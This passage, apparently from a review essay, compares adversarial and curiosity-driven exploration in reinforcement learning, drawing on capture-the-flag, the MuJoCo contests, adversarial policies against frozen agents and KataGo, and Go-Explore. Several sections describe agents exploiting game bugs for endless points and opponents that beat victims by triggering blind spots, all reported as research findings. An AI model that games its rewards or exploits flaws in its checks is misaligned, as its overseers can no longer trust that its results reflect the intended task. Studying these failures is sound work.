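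Together, the two policies provably cover the environment in a limited sense. Every state will be within T steps of one that the agent visits, where T is the length of Control's turn. The proof assumes that Control can always reach a quiet state in exactly T steps. In the grid experiments, turns lasted 32 steps and rooms were 12 cells across. Opposite corners of such a room are about 22 moves apart, so visiting one cell could satisfy the guarantee for the whole room.

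The main experiment used four rooms, some quiet and some with lights that changed colour at random. Adversarial Surprise visited all four over the course of training, and visited significantly more rooms per episode than RND or asymmetric self-play. The lights distracted RND. Asymmetric self-play failed because Alice could use the randomness to produce states that Bob had little chance of reproducing. In a version of the video game *Doom* where the player moves sideways to dodge fire, Adversarial Surprise reached every position along the line within 1,000 training steps, while RND missed both ends.

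This is evidence that an adversarial method can cover more of an environment than a curiosity method. But Fickinger and colleagues built the four-room test to contain the kind of noise their method was designed to handle, so it is weak evidence about environments without such noise. The *Doom* map also covers a very short period of training, so RND may have reached the ends later.

The choice of runs is a more serious problem. Fickinger and colleagues state in an appendix that they ran each method six times and compared the top three runs as a measure of best-case performance, though the caption to their Atari results gives five. Suppose a method visits four rooms in three of its six runs and one room in the other three. It averages 2.5 rooms overall, but its top three runs average 4, the same as a method that visits four rooms every time. The published curves can therefore show how well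 each method performs at its best, but not how often it performs that well.

The experiments also provide some evidence about skills. In a world with a quiet room and a noisy room joined by a door, Control first learned to go to the quiet room. Explore then learned to go back to the far side of the noisy room. In response, Control learned to shut itself in by locking the door. Competition seems essential to that last step, because an agent that only avoids surprise has no reason to lock a door if nothing will take it back out.

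Another skill, flipping a switch to stop the lights from changing, did not require competition. Adversarial Surprise learned to do this, while RND and asymmetric self-play did not. But SMiRL, a single-agent method that rewards predictable observations, flipped the switch about as often as Adversarial Surprise. The reward for predictable observations therefore explains the behaviour better than competition does.

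### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a teacher to choose tasks that the student does badly on, while the student learns to do well on them. The basic objective resembles Alice's more than AMIGo's, because it rewards the teacher when the student fails. As written, it would reward an impossible task as much as any other task that the student always fails.

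*PIMAEX* (2025) measures state coverage against RND, but its agents reward one another for exploring instead of competing. All the methods that used RND, with or without these peer rewards, had similar coverage by the end of training, though differences were clearer within single episodes. These results come from the best run of each method, a weakness shared by the tests of Adversarial Surprise.

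*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that self-play helps exploration in two-player games and describes exploration as significantly harder elsewhere. It criticises novelty bonuses, arguing that training a policy to chase a reward that keeps changing wastes experience. The same objection seems to apply to asymmetric self-play, since the value of each of Alice's tasks changes whenever Bob improves.

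A search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that compares the state coverage of an adversarial goal-setter with that of RND, ICM or counts. Such a comparison could use the same measurements as Kayal and colleagues' study of four intrinsic rewards. They recorded how many distinct observations and positions each agent covered, and how many steps it took to find the reward for the first, second and third time. The gap between the first and third discoveries would help show whether an adversarial goal-setter makes an agent better at finding rewards or only quicker to return to them.

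## Capture-the-flag and its missing curiosity baseline

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that learned a team video game by playing one another and then beat strong human players. The DeepMind researchers also tracked which behaviours the agents picked up and dropped during training. The experiment cannot show whether competition explores more broadly than curiosity, because none of the agents received a novelty bonus. It does show that agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing in this game.

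### Rivals, random maps and game events

The game is capture-the-flag in *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter that DeepMind modified to look less violent. A player scores by touching the other team's flag, carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be at the base. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

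Each agent saw an 84-by-84-pixel image and, 15 times a second, chose one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. A game lasted 4,500 steps, and training lasted about 450,000 games, or two billion steps. The map changed from game to game. Indoor maps were mazes of rooms and corridors, and outdoor maps were hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti.

Thirty agents trained in parallel in two-against-two matches, and the training program favoured players of similar skill. Once it had picked one agent for a match, it was about seven times as likely to add an agent that the first would beat half the time as one that the first would beat five times in six. The program also used a method called population-based training, in which it periodically compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, the program replaced that agent's network and settings with copies of the stronger agent's,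 then randomly raised or lowered a few of the copied settings by 20%.

A win or loss at the end of a game is a very weak signal to learn from. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, a win counts for only about 1% of its value 30 seconds before the end, and for practically nothing at the start. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for events during the game as well:

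r = w(event)

There are 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or a teammate capturing the flag, and w gives the reward or penalty for each. *Quake III*'s default scoring gives 6 points for a capture, 5 for a teammate's capture, 2 for tagging a flag carrier, 1 each for three other events and nothing for the remaining seven. The main agent, FTW ("For The Win"), instead has its own weights, which population-based training adjusts. Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the opposing flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

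*Capture the Flag*, a DeepMind article about the work (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), says that the agents learn from a single signal per match, whether their team won. The program uses that signal to select weights for the 13 events, but the networks themselves learn from the events. People chose the events and decided whether each would start as a reward or a penalty, and changing a weight by 20% can never turn one into the other.

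### Why the evolved rewards are not curiosity

These internal rewards are easy to mistake for curiosity because each agent has its own, separate from the final result. The term "intrinsically motivated" adds to the confusion. Jaderberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Satinder Singh and others that takes an evolutionary view of such learning, in which an agent's internal rewards are whatever helps it succeed.

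Unlike the prediction-error bonus that Burda and colleagues studied, the event weights don't depend on whether an event is new or surprising. If an agent's weight for a capture is 6, its first capture and its 10,000th both earn 6, though a novelty bonus would have faded by then. An agent earns nothing for entering a room it has never seen. The weights also persist only if they help agents win, so unlike a novelty bonus, they are tied to the task.

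Two other parts of the system look more like curiosity. FTW has a fast network that updates at every step and a slow one that updates every 5 to 20 steps and predicts the fast one's representation. The researchers call the gap between the prediction and the representation the agent's "surprise", but training penalises this gap, whereas a curiosity method would reward it. All the agents learn a side task called pixel control, which trains extra policies to change the image on the screen. This helps the network learn useful features, but the agent doesn't act on those policies.

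### The five agents they compared

The main comparison was between FTW and four simpler agents. One test removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of the same agent collected together in a match.

| Agent | Training partners and opponents | Reward | Flags collected without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Win, draw or loss | Not reported |
| Self-play with event rewards | Copies of itself | *Quake III* points | 9 |
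| Population with event rewards | Population of 30 | *Quake III* points | 14 |
| FTW without the slow network | Population of 30 | Evolved weights | 23 |
| FTW | Population of 30 | Evolved weights | 37 |

The researchers rated the agents' skill in the full game with the Elo system from chess, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning. Teammates' ratings add up, so two players who are each 100 points stronger than their opponents should win about 76% of their games. FTW ended near 1,600. Self-play agents trained on *Quake III* points levelled off below the level of strong human players, and those trained only on wins stayed close to 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random.

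That last result is a problem for the idea of exploration by exploitation, because the reward came too late for agents to learn from it. A shorter game or a discount factor closer to 1 might have changed this, so the result doesn't show that rivalry is useless without event rewards. But it does mean that the agents relied heavily on the researchers' choice of events to start learning.

The effect of varied rivals is harder to isolate. Replacing copies of the agent with a population raised the flag count from 9 to 14, but population-based training also tunes the learning rate and other settings, which could explain some of the gain. Adding the slow network raised the count by 14 without changing how the program chose opponents.

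Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents on flag collection alone, with no opponents and 1 point for each pickup or capture. On that task, the full agent averaged 44 flags after this training and 37 after training on capture-the-flag. Without the slow network, the averages were 30 and 23. Agents trained without opponents did better both times, but the competitive agents had never played the test task and still collected more than three-quarters as many flags. This is the experiment's only comparison between training with and without opponents, and it measures performance rather than exploration.

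The researchers could have added a curiosity baseline to this list by giving a novelty bonus to the self-play agent that learned nothing from wins alone. This would have tested whether novelty could replace the 13 event weights. A bonus for new images would reward the agent for nearly everything it saw, because each game had a new maze, randomly placed pictures on the walls and three other players moving about. A bonus for reaching new positions within the current game would probably be a fairer test.

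### How the agents compared with people

Forty people who had experience with first-person games played in tournaments with and against the FTW agents, on indoor maps that neither the people nor the agents had seen. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents.

Some of this advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. The agents landed 80% of their tags and took 258 milliseconds to respond when an opponent came into view, while people landed 48% and took 559 milliseconds. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more than half of their games. In a later study, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won 21% of their games against them.

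### What the behaviour clusters measure

To find out what the agents were doing, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each type of agent they analysed, with a pair of agents playing a pair of scripted bots. They then looked for recurring behaviours in four steps:

1. They cut the games into clips of two seconds, or 30 steps.
2. They described each step with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent held a flag, what kind of room it was in and whether it could see its teammate.
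3. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers.
4. A clustering program sorted 400,000 of these compressed clips into 32 groups.

Many of the groups matched familiar tactics. One was camping at the opponents' base, waiting there for the flag to reappear. Agents learned this early, but the researchers saw it only in agents with the slow network. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline to agents learning to divide the work. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

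These changes look like an autocurriculum, but the evolving rewards could also explain them. Base defence returned as the internal penalty for conceding a capture grew, so the agents may have been responding to the larger penalty as much as to better attackers. An experiment could separate the two effects by fixing the reward weights partway through training and checking whether defence still returned.

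The clusters are closer to a measure of skill diversity than of state coverage, but they aren't quite either. The researchers set the number of clusters at 32 in advance, so that number isn't a count of the agents' skills. Some clusters, such as waiting to return to the game after being tagged, aren't skills.

How evenly an agent divides its time among the clusters would be more informative. One standard measure is

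effective number of behaviours = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of time in cluster i. An agent that spends a quarter of its time in each of four clusters scores 4. One that spends 97% in a single cluster and 1% in each of three others scores about 1.2, although it too uses four. Jaderberg and colleagues had the data for this calculation but used it to compare agents with people. The agents' mix of behaviours was most like the human mix after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

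The population may also have been less varied than its size suggests. When a weak agent copies a stronger one, their policies become identical and diverge again only through further training. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limitations of their method.

The capture-the-flag paper includes heat maps of where agents went in a few games but doesn't report how much of a map they visited. Low coverage would not have been a fault in this game, because once an agent knows the way between the two bases, visiting every other room takes time that it could spend capturing flags.

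### Strong tactics but no reported loopholes

The paper reports no environment exploit. Agents that camp at the opponents' base benefit from knowing where the flag will reappear, but this isn't an exploit, because the flag is supposed to reappear there and human players use the same tactic. The scripted bots that came with *Quake III* also have a setting for camping. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) lists camping at one's own base to protect the flag among the strategies that agents can learn in a grid version of the game.

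Designers sometimes decide that a legal tactic spoils a game. *SPLASH!* (2025) uses a version of capture-the-flag for simulated boats, in which players must wait after each tag before tagging again, to stop agents from constantly guarding their flag with repeated tags. Without that rule, constant guarding would be legal and wouldn't exploit a fault in the simulator.

Jaderberg and colleagues closed one possible loophole by rotating each indoor map at random. If the bases had always lain in the same directions, agents could have used the picture of the sky around the map as a compass. The researchers don't report that any agent had done this. A paper may report few loopholes even if its agents are good at finding them, because the designers may already have closed some.

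Two professional games testers found the clearest exploit in the study by playing a pair of FTW agents repeatedly on one complex map. They drew maps of the agents' preferred routes, learned to avoid them, and after six hours could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. This was an opponent exploit, because it relied on the agents' habits. It also suggests that strong competitive agents can follow quite predictable routes.

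The behaviour clusters would be a poor way to find environment exploits. Their 56 features cover flags, tags, distances, rooms and who can see whom, but not jumping, height or contact with walls. An agent that slipped through a wall on its way to the flag might be put in the same cluster as one that used the corridor. The lack of reported loopholes is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

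### Curiosity in later team games

A search found no later paper that trained curiosity-driven agents in capture-the-flag. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) uses hand-set rewards for events, such as 50 points for grabbing the flag and 100 for bringing it home. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a grid-world version of the game to study the effects of varying the maps and players.

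Research on simulated football comes closer to the missing comparison. *Never Explore Repeatedly in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests several exploration methods in Google Research Football, where rewards are sparse, and proposes a way to stop agents from revisiting places they have explored. However, it treats football as cooperation within a team and does not compare curiosity with self-play. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (2022) rewards agents for their own prediction errors, for the team's joint error or for both, but its agents only have to reach landmarks together and face no opposing team.

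In another football study, *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023), five-a-side teams trained on sparse rewards alone learned to keep the ball without attacking. The researchers think the players scored too rarely early in training and conceded too soon, which taught them to play safe. The problem was milder in eleven-a-side games, where more players meant more chances to score by accident. A novelty bonus for taking the ball to new parts of the pitch might also have led to those first goals, but the researchers instead suggest more detailed rewards or a series of increasingly difficult tasks.

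## MuJoCo contests and the situations self-play never visited

Simulated wrestlers and penalty takers have the same difficulty as those football teams, because an agent that can't stand will almost never win. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* by temporarily rewarding basic movement. Their agents then learned to duck, tackle and feint through competition. Two years later, a different group beat several of these agents with opponents that lay on the ground. Neither group trained a curiosity-driven agent, so the experiments can't compare competition with curiosity, but they do show some of what competition leaves unexplored.

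### Four contests and a temporary reward

The contests run in MuJoCo, the physics simulator also used for SwimmerGather. Two agents compete, each controlling either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or an "ant", a four-legged body with 8.

| Contest | What the agents do | Reward for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Start face to face and run to goals on opposite sides | +1,000 for arriving first and −1,000 for the other agent, or −1,000 each if neither arrives |
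| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker | Runner: +1,000 or −1,000. Blocker: +1,000 for stopping the runner and finishing on its feet, 0 for stopping the runner but finishing on the ground, −1,000 for failing |
| Sumo | Knock the other agent down or push it out of the ring | +1,000 or −1,000, and −1,000 each for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | A penalty shootout | +1,000 or −1,000, plus up to 1,000 more for a goalkeeper that saves the shot, touches the ball and stays standing |

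Bansal and colleagues argue that agents can learn complex behaviour in a very simple world if their opponents make the task complex. Blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners learned to duck under it. In one sumo run, a humanoid charged at its opponent, which tried to trick it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. Different random seeds often led to different behaviours, which suggests some skill diversity, although nobody counted the skills.

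None of this could begin until the agents had basic motor skills. A kicker earns nothing for the result until it reaches the ball and gets it past a goalkeeper, which random joint movements will hardly ever achieve. Bansal and colleagues therefore added what they call an exploration reward, paid at every step and gradually withdrawn:

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) · 1[t = T] · R

Here s_t is the exploration reward at step t, R is the reward for the result, and 1[t = T] is 1 on the last step and 0 before it. The weight α_t falls steadily to zero over the first part of training. For a sumo humanoid, s_t is 5 if its body is upright and −5 if not, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impact. When α_t is 0.5, a humanoid standing 2 units from the centre earns about 1.5 a step and another 500 if it wins. Once α_t reaches zero, it earns nothing for standing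 and 1,000 for winning.

Despite its name, the exploration reward is not a curiosity bonus. Like the event rewards in capture-the-flag, it doesn't fade with repetition. The researchers also built specific guidance into it, such as giving kickers more reward when they were close to the ball and the ball was close to the goal.

Competition alone was not enough for the agents' early exploration. Bansal and colleagues call the temporary reward crucial because without it the agents could not find the reward for winning. They give no figures for agents trained without it, but the self-play agents in capture-the-flag failed in much the same way when they learned only from wins. The phase-out typically took 10% to 15% of training. It lasted 500 rounds of learning in most contests, or about 205 million recorded steps, and twice as long in Kick and Defend.

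Replacing s_t with a novelty bonus would have been a useful test of curiosity, but the researchers didn't run that baseline in any of the contests. A novelty bonus alone might not have worked. A humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom, and sorting each into 30 bins, as the hide-and-seek counts did, gives about 10³⁴ possible postures. A humanoid flailing on the floor would keep finding new postures without ever learning to stand.

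### What the ablation compared

To check whether the complex behaviour came from the exploration reward or from competition, Bansal and colleagues trained a second set of agents that kept the exploration reward throughout, in addition to the reward for the result. They played the two sets against each other at intervals during training, with 800 games for each measurement. In both sumo and Kick and Defend, the agents whose exploration reward had been removed won by a clear margin.

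The agents that kept this reward had mostly learned to collect it. Sumo humanoids stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. Goalkeepers concentrated on standing and did not learn to defend, while kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This is unsurprising, because a humanoid that stands at the centre for 300 steps, at 5 points a step, collects about 1,500 points. That is more than it gets for winning, and a quick win stops it from collecting more.

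Bansal and colleagues conclude that the skills came mostly from competition, which is plausible because no term in the exploration reward encourages ducking or feinting. The ablation shows that a hand-written reward does harm if it stays too long. But it doesn't measure how much an opponent adds over training alone, because both sets of agents had opponents.

The researchers also had to begin training with little variation in starting positions and gradually increase it. Kickers could not learn to kick if the ball and the players started in widely varying positions, but with fixed positions they learned a kick that worked from only one spot. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, random walls had helped the agents reach later stages, so variety seems to help only once agents can make use of it.

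### Choosing the opponents

Training each agent against the latest version of its opponent worked badly because one side would pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues switched to opponents drawn at random from earlier in training, and tested how far back to go. If the opponent is now on version v, the program picks a version between δv and v. At version 1,000, δ = 0.5 gives versions 500 to 1,000, and δ = 0 allows any version.

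They trained sumo agents under four settings and played them against one another, averaging over 30 points in training.

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid wins | Ant wins |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Many bouts were draws, so the win rates do not average 50%. Training against only the latest opponent gave the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best setting differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its rival learns nothing. Humanoids trained against the whole history of opponents lost 54% of their bouts, about as many as those trained against only the latest one.

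*Competitive self-play*, OpenAI's account by Bansal, Mordatch and colleagues, describes how long training also produced policies so closely tailored to particular opponents that they failed against new ones. The remedy was to train several policies in parallel and have each face the others and their past versions. With a pool of three, the best humanoid wrestler did significantly better than the best of three trained separately, though ants gained little.

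A recent result instead favors training against an agent's current self over training against older versions. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) reports that, in this four-player card game, an agent won 43.5% of games against a rule-based player after training against its current self, 40.6% after training against older versions, and 37.8% after training against only that rule-based player. Each figure comes from a single small training run, and Patwa's explanation, that a fixed opponent leads games through a narrow range of situations, is a hypothesis.

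### Sumo wrestlers in the wind

One experiment compared a competitive agent with an agent trained alone. Bansal and colleagues took a humanoid trained in sumo wrestling, removed its opponent and exposed it to wind, which it had never encountered. Each gust lost a tenth of its force at every step, and a new gust came every 50 steps. They gave the same test to a humanoid that had the same type of network but had learned only to walk.

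| Initial force of each gust | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo agent, average steps before failing | 372 | 327 | 247 | 181 | 123 |
| Walking agent, average steps before failing | 179 | 139 | 116 | 103 | 95 |

The averages cover 200 episodes of at most 500 steps. The sumo agent lasted about twice as long in the weakest wind and about 1.3 times as long in the strongest. Its opponents pushed it often during training, which probably explains why some of its balance carried over.

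The comparison is weaker evidence about competition in general. The sumo agent's task was to stay upright, and it had also received the exploration reward for standing, whereas the walker had learned to move forward, which makes a body easier to topple. Bansal and colleagues don't say whether the two had equal amounts of training. A better control would be a lone humanoid rewarded for standing while random forces push it. It might do as well as the sumo agent, since the benefit seems to come from being pushed, whether or not a rival does it. The test also covers only one skill, and the walker had no novelty bonus.

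### New opponents for old agents

OpenAI released the trained agents, so other researchers could look for gaps in what the agents had learned. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) froze one of these agents, the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could not see inside the victim's network. It learned only by playing, with a reward at the end of each game and no exploration reward.

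Because the victim no longer changes, it is effectively part of the environment, and the adversary is doing ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, so the adversary used between 1.5% and 3% as many.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for the blocker that had trained alongside the runner. The adversary never stood up. It fell to the ground and twisted into odd positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Adversaries in Kick and Defend also beat most of their victims without standing.

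In sumo, the adversary lost as soon as it fell, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than the best self-play opponents. It did poorly against ants. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant has fewer joints, so the adversary's joint positions make up 15 of the numbers an ant victim observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid.

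Gleave and colleagues found out how the adversary won by running a control in which the runner could not see its opponent's movements. They replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Opponent in You Shall Not Pass | Wins against normal runner | Wins against blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker from self-play | 47% | 78% |
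| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Against an ordinary blocker, the runner did worse when it could not see. But against the adversary, the runner won 99% of games blindfolded and only 14% when it could see. The adversary therefore won by exploiting how the runner responded to what it saw, and barely got in its way.

### What self-play had left out

An obvious explanation is that the runner had never met anything like the adversary and got confused. That is only part of it. Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both should have looked strange to the victims, but each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. (In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so kickers were less reliable.)

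The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks during play, and fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced. Under that model, the adversary's games were the least likely, and the random opponent's were only slightly more likely. Both opponents were therefore unfamiliar to the runner, but it lost only to the adversary. A self-play agent can handle many situations it has not practised. The adversary had searched for the few it could not handle, and a measure of state coverage would probably not have predicted which those were.

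Nobody checked the training history for what the runners had encountered. Humanoids that could not yet stand must have spent a lot of time on the ground, and training against old opponents would have brought some of them back later. So the runners had probably seen fallen bodies, but not in these particular positions.

The two groups also scored the games differently, which may account for some of the gap. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker nothing for stopping the runner if it finished on the ground. Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a full win for the blocker. Under the original rewards, an adversary that never stands and stops 86% of runners would average

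0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −140

while a blocker that stops 47% and is always on its feet afterwards would average

0.47 × 1,000 − 0.53 × 1,000 = −60.

The ordinary blocker scores higher than one that lies down as long as it is standing after at least 83% of its successes. Self-play therefore gave blockers little incentive to develop the lying-down strategy, even if one had stumbled on it. Sumo's original rules similarly discouraged falling, because a wrestler that fell before its opponent touched it caused a draw, which cost both wrestlers 1,000 points. The designers' rewards had steered self-play away from part of the space that the adversaries later searched. But those rewards gave the runner no incentive to ignore prone opponents, since it would have gained 1,000 points by getting past one.

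When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one originally had. But it had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path, so the runner's further training may have fixed the first weakness.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) used curiosity to train attackers for these contests in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*. They argued that earlier adversaries explored poorly because they relied on random noise in their actions. They added bonuses for visiting states evenly or for moving away from regions already explored, and reduced the bonuses' influence when they distracted from winning. Their adversary won 83.91% of games in You Shall Not Pass, and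 they report that it outperformed Gleave's method there and in Kick and Defend. Gleave's original paper reported a higher win rate of 86%, so the two papers evidently tested under different conditions, and only the comparison within the later paper is informative.

The adversary with a bonus for leaving explored regions learned to intercept the runner, while Zheng and colleagues show the adversary without bonuses collapsing on the ground. This is evidence that novelty bonuses help a single learner find weaknesses that remain after self-play. It doesn't test curiosity against competition, because both adversaries faced the same frozen opponent and received a reward for beating it.

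The same thing happens in Go, with far stronger agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that learned by self-play and plays well above human level. Using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary won more than 97% of games, mostly by tricking KataGo into letting a large ring of its own stones be captured. The same adversary loses to human amateurs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: practice from positions that show the attack, nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender, and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat these defences in 92%, 90% and 78% of games, usually with variations on the same ring. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play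 itself is the cause, and suggest that playing only an identical opponent "may discourage exploration". They did not test this directly.

### How much a strong player needs to cover

A good defence of self-play is that a competitive agent only needs to know the situations that strong play leads to, so exploring the rest wastes time. Theory partly supports this. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an agent at such an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues also expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits and trained KataGo to resist them.

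A player can ignore a lot, but less than the reply suggests. If each player makes three moves and has ten options each time, there are a million possible games. A player that has settled on its own moves can rule out all but 1,000 of them. If both sides always play their best move, only one game remains, and strong play covers that game and perhaps a few close to it. The other 999 still matter because the opponent decides whether they happen. An equilibrium strategy has good answers in all of them, which the frozen agents lacked.

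KataGo searches ahead before every move, and more search reduces the adversary's success. But the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The search relies on a network trained by self-play to evaluate the positions it reaches, so a blind spot in the network can cause errors in the search too.

How much this matters depends on the agent's future opponents. If they all come from the same kind of training, the unvisited situations will seldom arise and the reply holds up well. It fails once an opponent can look for weaknesses. It is also little help to someone who uses self-play to test an environment, because the simulator could have a fault in a part of the game that strong players avoid.

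Wider exploration might come from some of the methods used to train these adversaries. Gleave and colleagues think their attack would succeed even against self-play pairs that had reached a stable equilibrium, because the adversary starts from a random point outside the range of strategies to which the victim had adapted. Wang and colleagues also started their adversary from a random network, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming better at Go. For future training, Gleave and colleagues propose continually adding new agents to the pool and letting each train for a long time against one fixed opponent.

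## Loopholes found by curiosity and other single-agent methods

Competition is not necessary for finding loopholes, since agents with no learning rival have found them too. Some of these agents were curious, some were part of search programs that look for new situations, and one learned only from the score. The loopholes they found include a way to score endless points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and several ways off a test map at the games company Electronic Arts. Researchers have usually not reported how many runs found nothing, so it is hard to say whether competition or single-agent methods find more loopholes.

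### Curious Pong players and the emulator

In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that curious agents did well in many Atari games. They wondered how much this depended on computer-controlled opponents that always play the same way, so they had one curiosity-driven network control both paddles in two-player *Pong*. The network had shared early layers and a separate output for each paddle. Its only reward was its error in predicting what would happen next, and neither the score nor the end of a game affected it.

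Rallies grew longer as training went on. Burda and colleagues explain a similar result in *Breakout* by noting that losing returns the game to a familiar layout with few surprises, and the same probably applied here. Eventually the rallies lasted so long that the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to actions. This "crashes the policy", in their words, and shows up as a sudden jump in their graph of episode length.

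So curious agents did disrupt the emulator, but it isn't clear that they exploited anything. Random colours are hard to predict, so they may have given the agents a large bonus, as would a television that the agents couldn't turn off. But Burda and colleagues don't report the bonus after the colours changed. The emulator may not have been at fault, since many Atari games cycled their colours after a while to protect television screens. The study also doesn't report how many runs reached this point, and most of its curves average only three runs.

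Neither paddle gained anything by beating the other, and the network had an incentive to keep the ball in play, so this is a single-agent result even though the game shows two players.

### Endless points in *Montezuma's Revenge*

The case with the best figures is *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which replaces the novelty bonus with an archive. It shrinks each frame of the game to 11 by 8 pixels with a few shades of grey, and treats frames that then look the same as one cell. For each cell, the archive stores a route from the start of the game. The program repeatedly picks a cell, restores the game to that point and explores with random actions. Novelty still guides the search, because the program favours cells it has visited or chosen less often. If it finds a higher-scoring route to a known cell, it replaces the old one.

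Each level of *Montezuma's Revenge* ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing until the game moves the player to the next level. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that prevents that move, which lets the player collect gems indefinitely. Atari fans had already listed this bug as the "treasure room curse".

Of 100 runs, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those (89%) the highest-scoring route used the bug. The bug stops a player from advancing, so Ecoffet and colleagues could remove affected routes by discarding any that ended below the highest level in the run's archive.

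A second experiment on the same game shows how much this figure depends on the search. This time the cells recorded the player's position, room, level and keys, and the program preferred cells on the highest level it had reached. It multiplied a cell's weight by 0.1 for each level below that, so a treasure room two levels back had a hundredth of the weight it would otherwise have had. All 50 runs completed at least seven levels, and none of the highest-scoring routes used the bug, compared with 51 of 57 in the first experiment. These figures cover only the best routes. Ecoffet and colleagues say the later runs spent less time on the bug, which suggests that at least some of them still found it.

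*First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, describes two more faults in the Atari version that researchers use, both of which hurt the agent. When the score passes 1 million, it rolls over, and the software records a loss of 1 million points. No earlier agent had scored enough to trigger this. The other fault prevents a player on its last life from reaching the next level. One version of Go-Explore had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, because dying carried no penalty, and it often reached the treasure room on its last life. The researchers corrected the score and ended that version's games at the first death.

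*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* reports another bug, which it says nobody had documented before. Its search runs many copies of the game with random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring copy, using the random network distillation (RND) error to break ties. In a room with a rope and a rolling skull, a player carrying a key can jump from the rope to the skull's platform. The game then takes the key and gives a reward, as though the player had used it. Another key eventually appears in the first room, so the player can repeat the trick forever.

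The paper doesn't report how many runs found this bug, though its main experiment on the game used 100. The researchers presumably noticed it because the loop kept the search on one level. They blocked it with code that detects the room and the jump, then treats the player as dead. Some of their best final agents also wait near the first room for new keys instead of fetching distant ones. The paper calls this a feature of the game, but another researcher might well count it as a loophole.

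Searching for new situations probably helped these programs find the two point-scoring bugs. They kept using the bugs because doing so raised their scores, just as the seekers kept surfing on boxes because it helped them win.

### A bug found from the score alone

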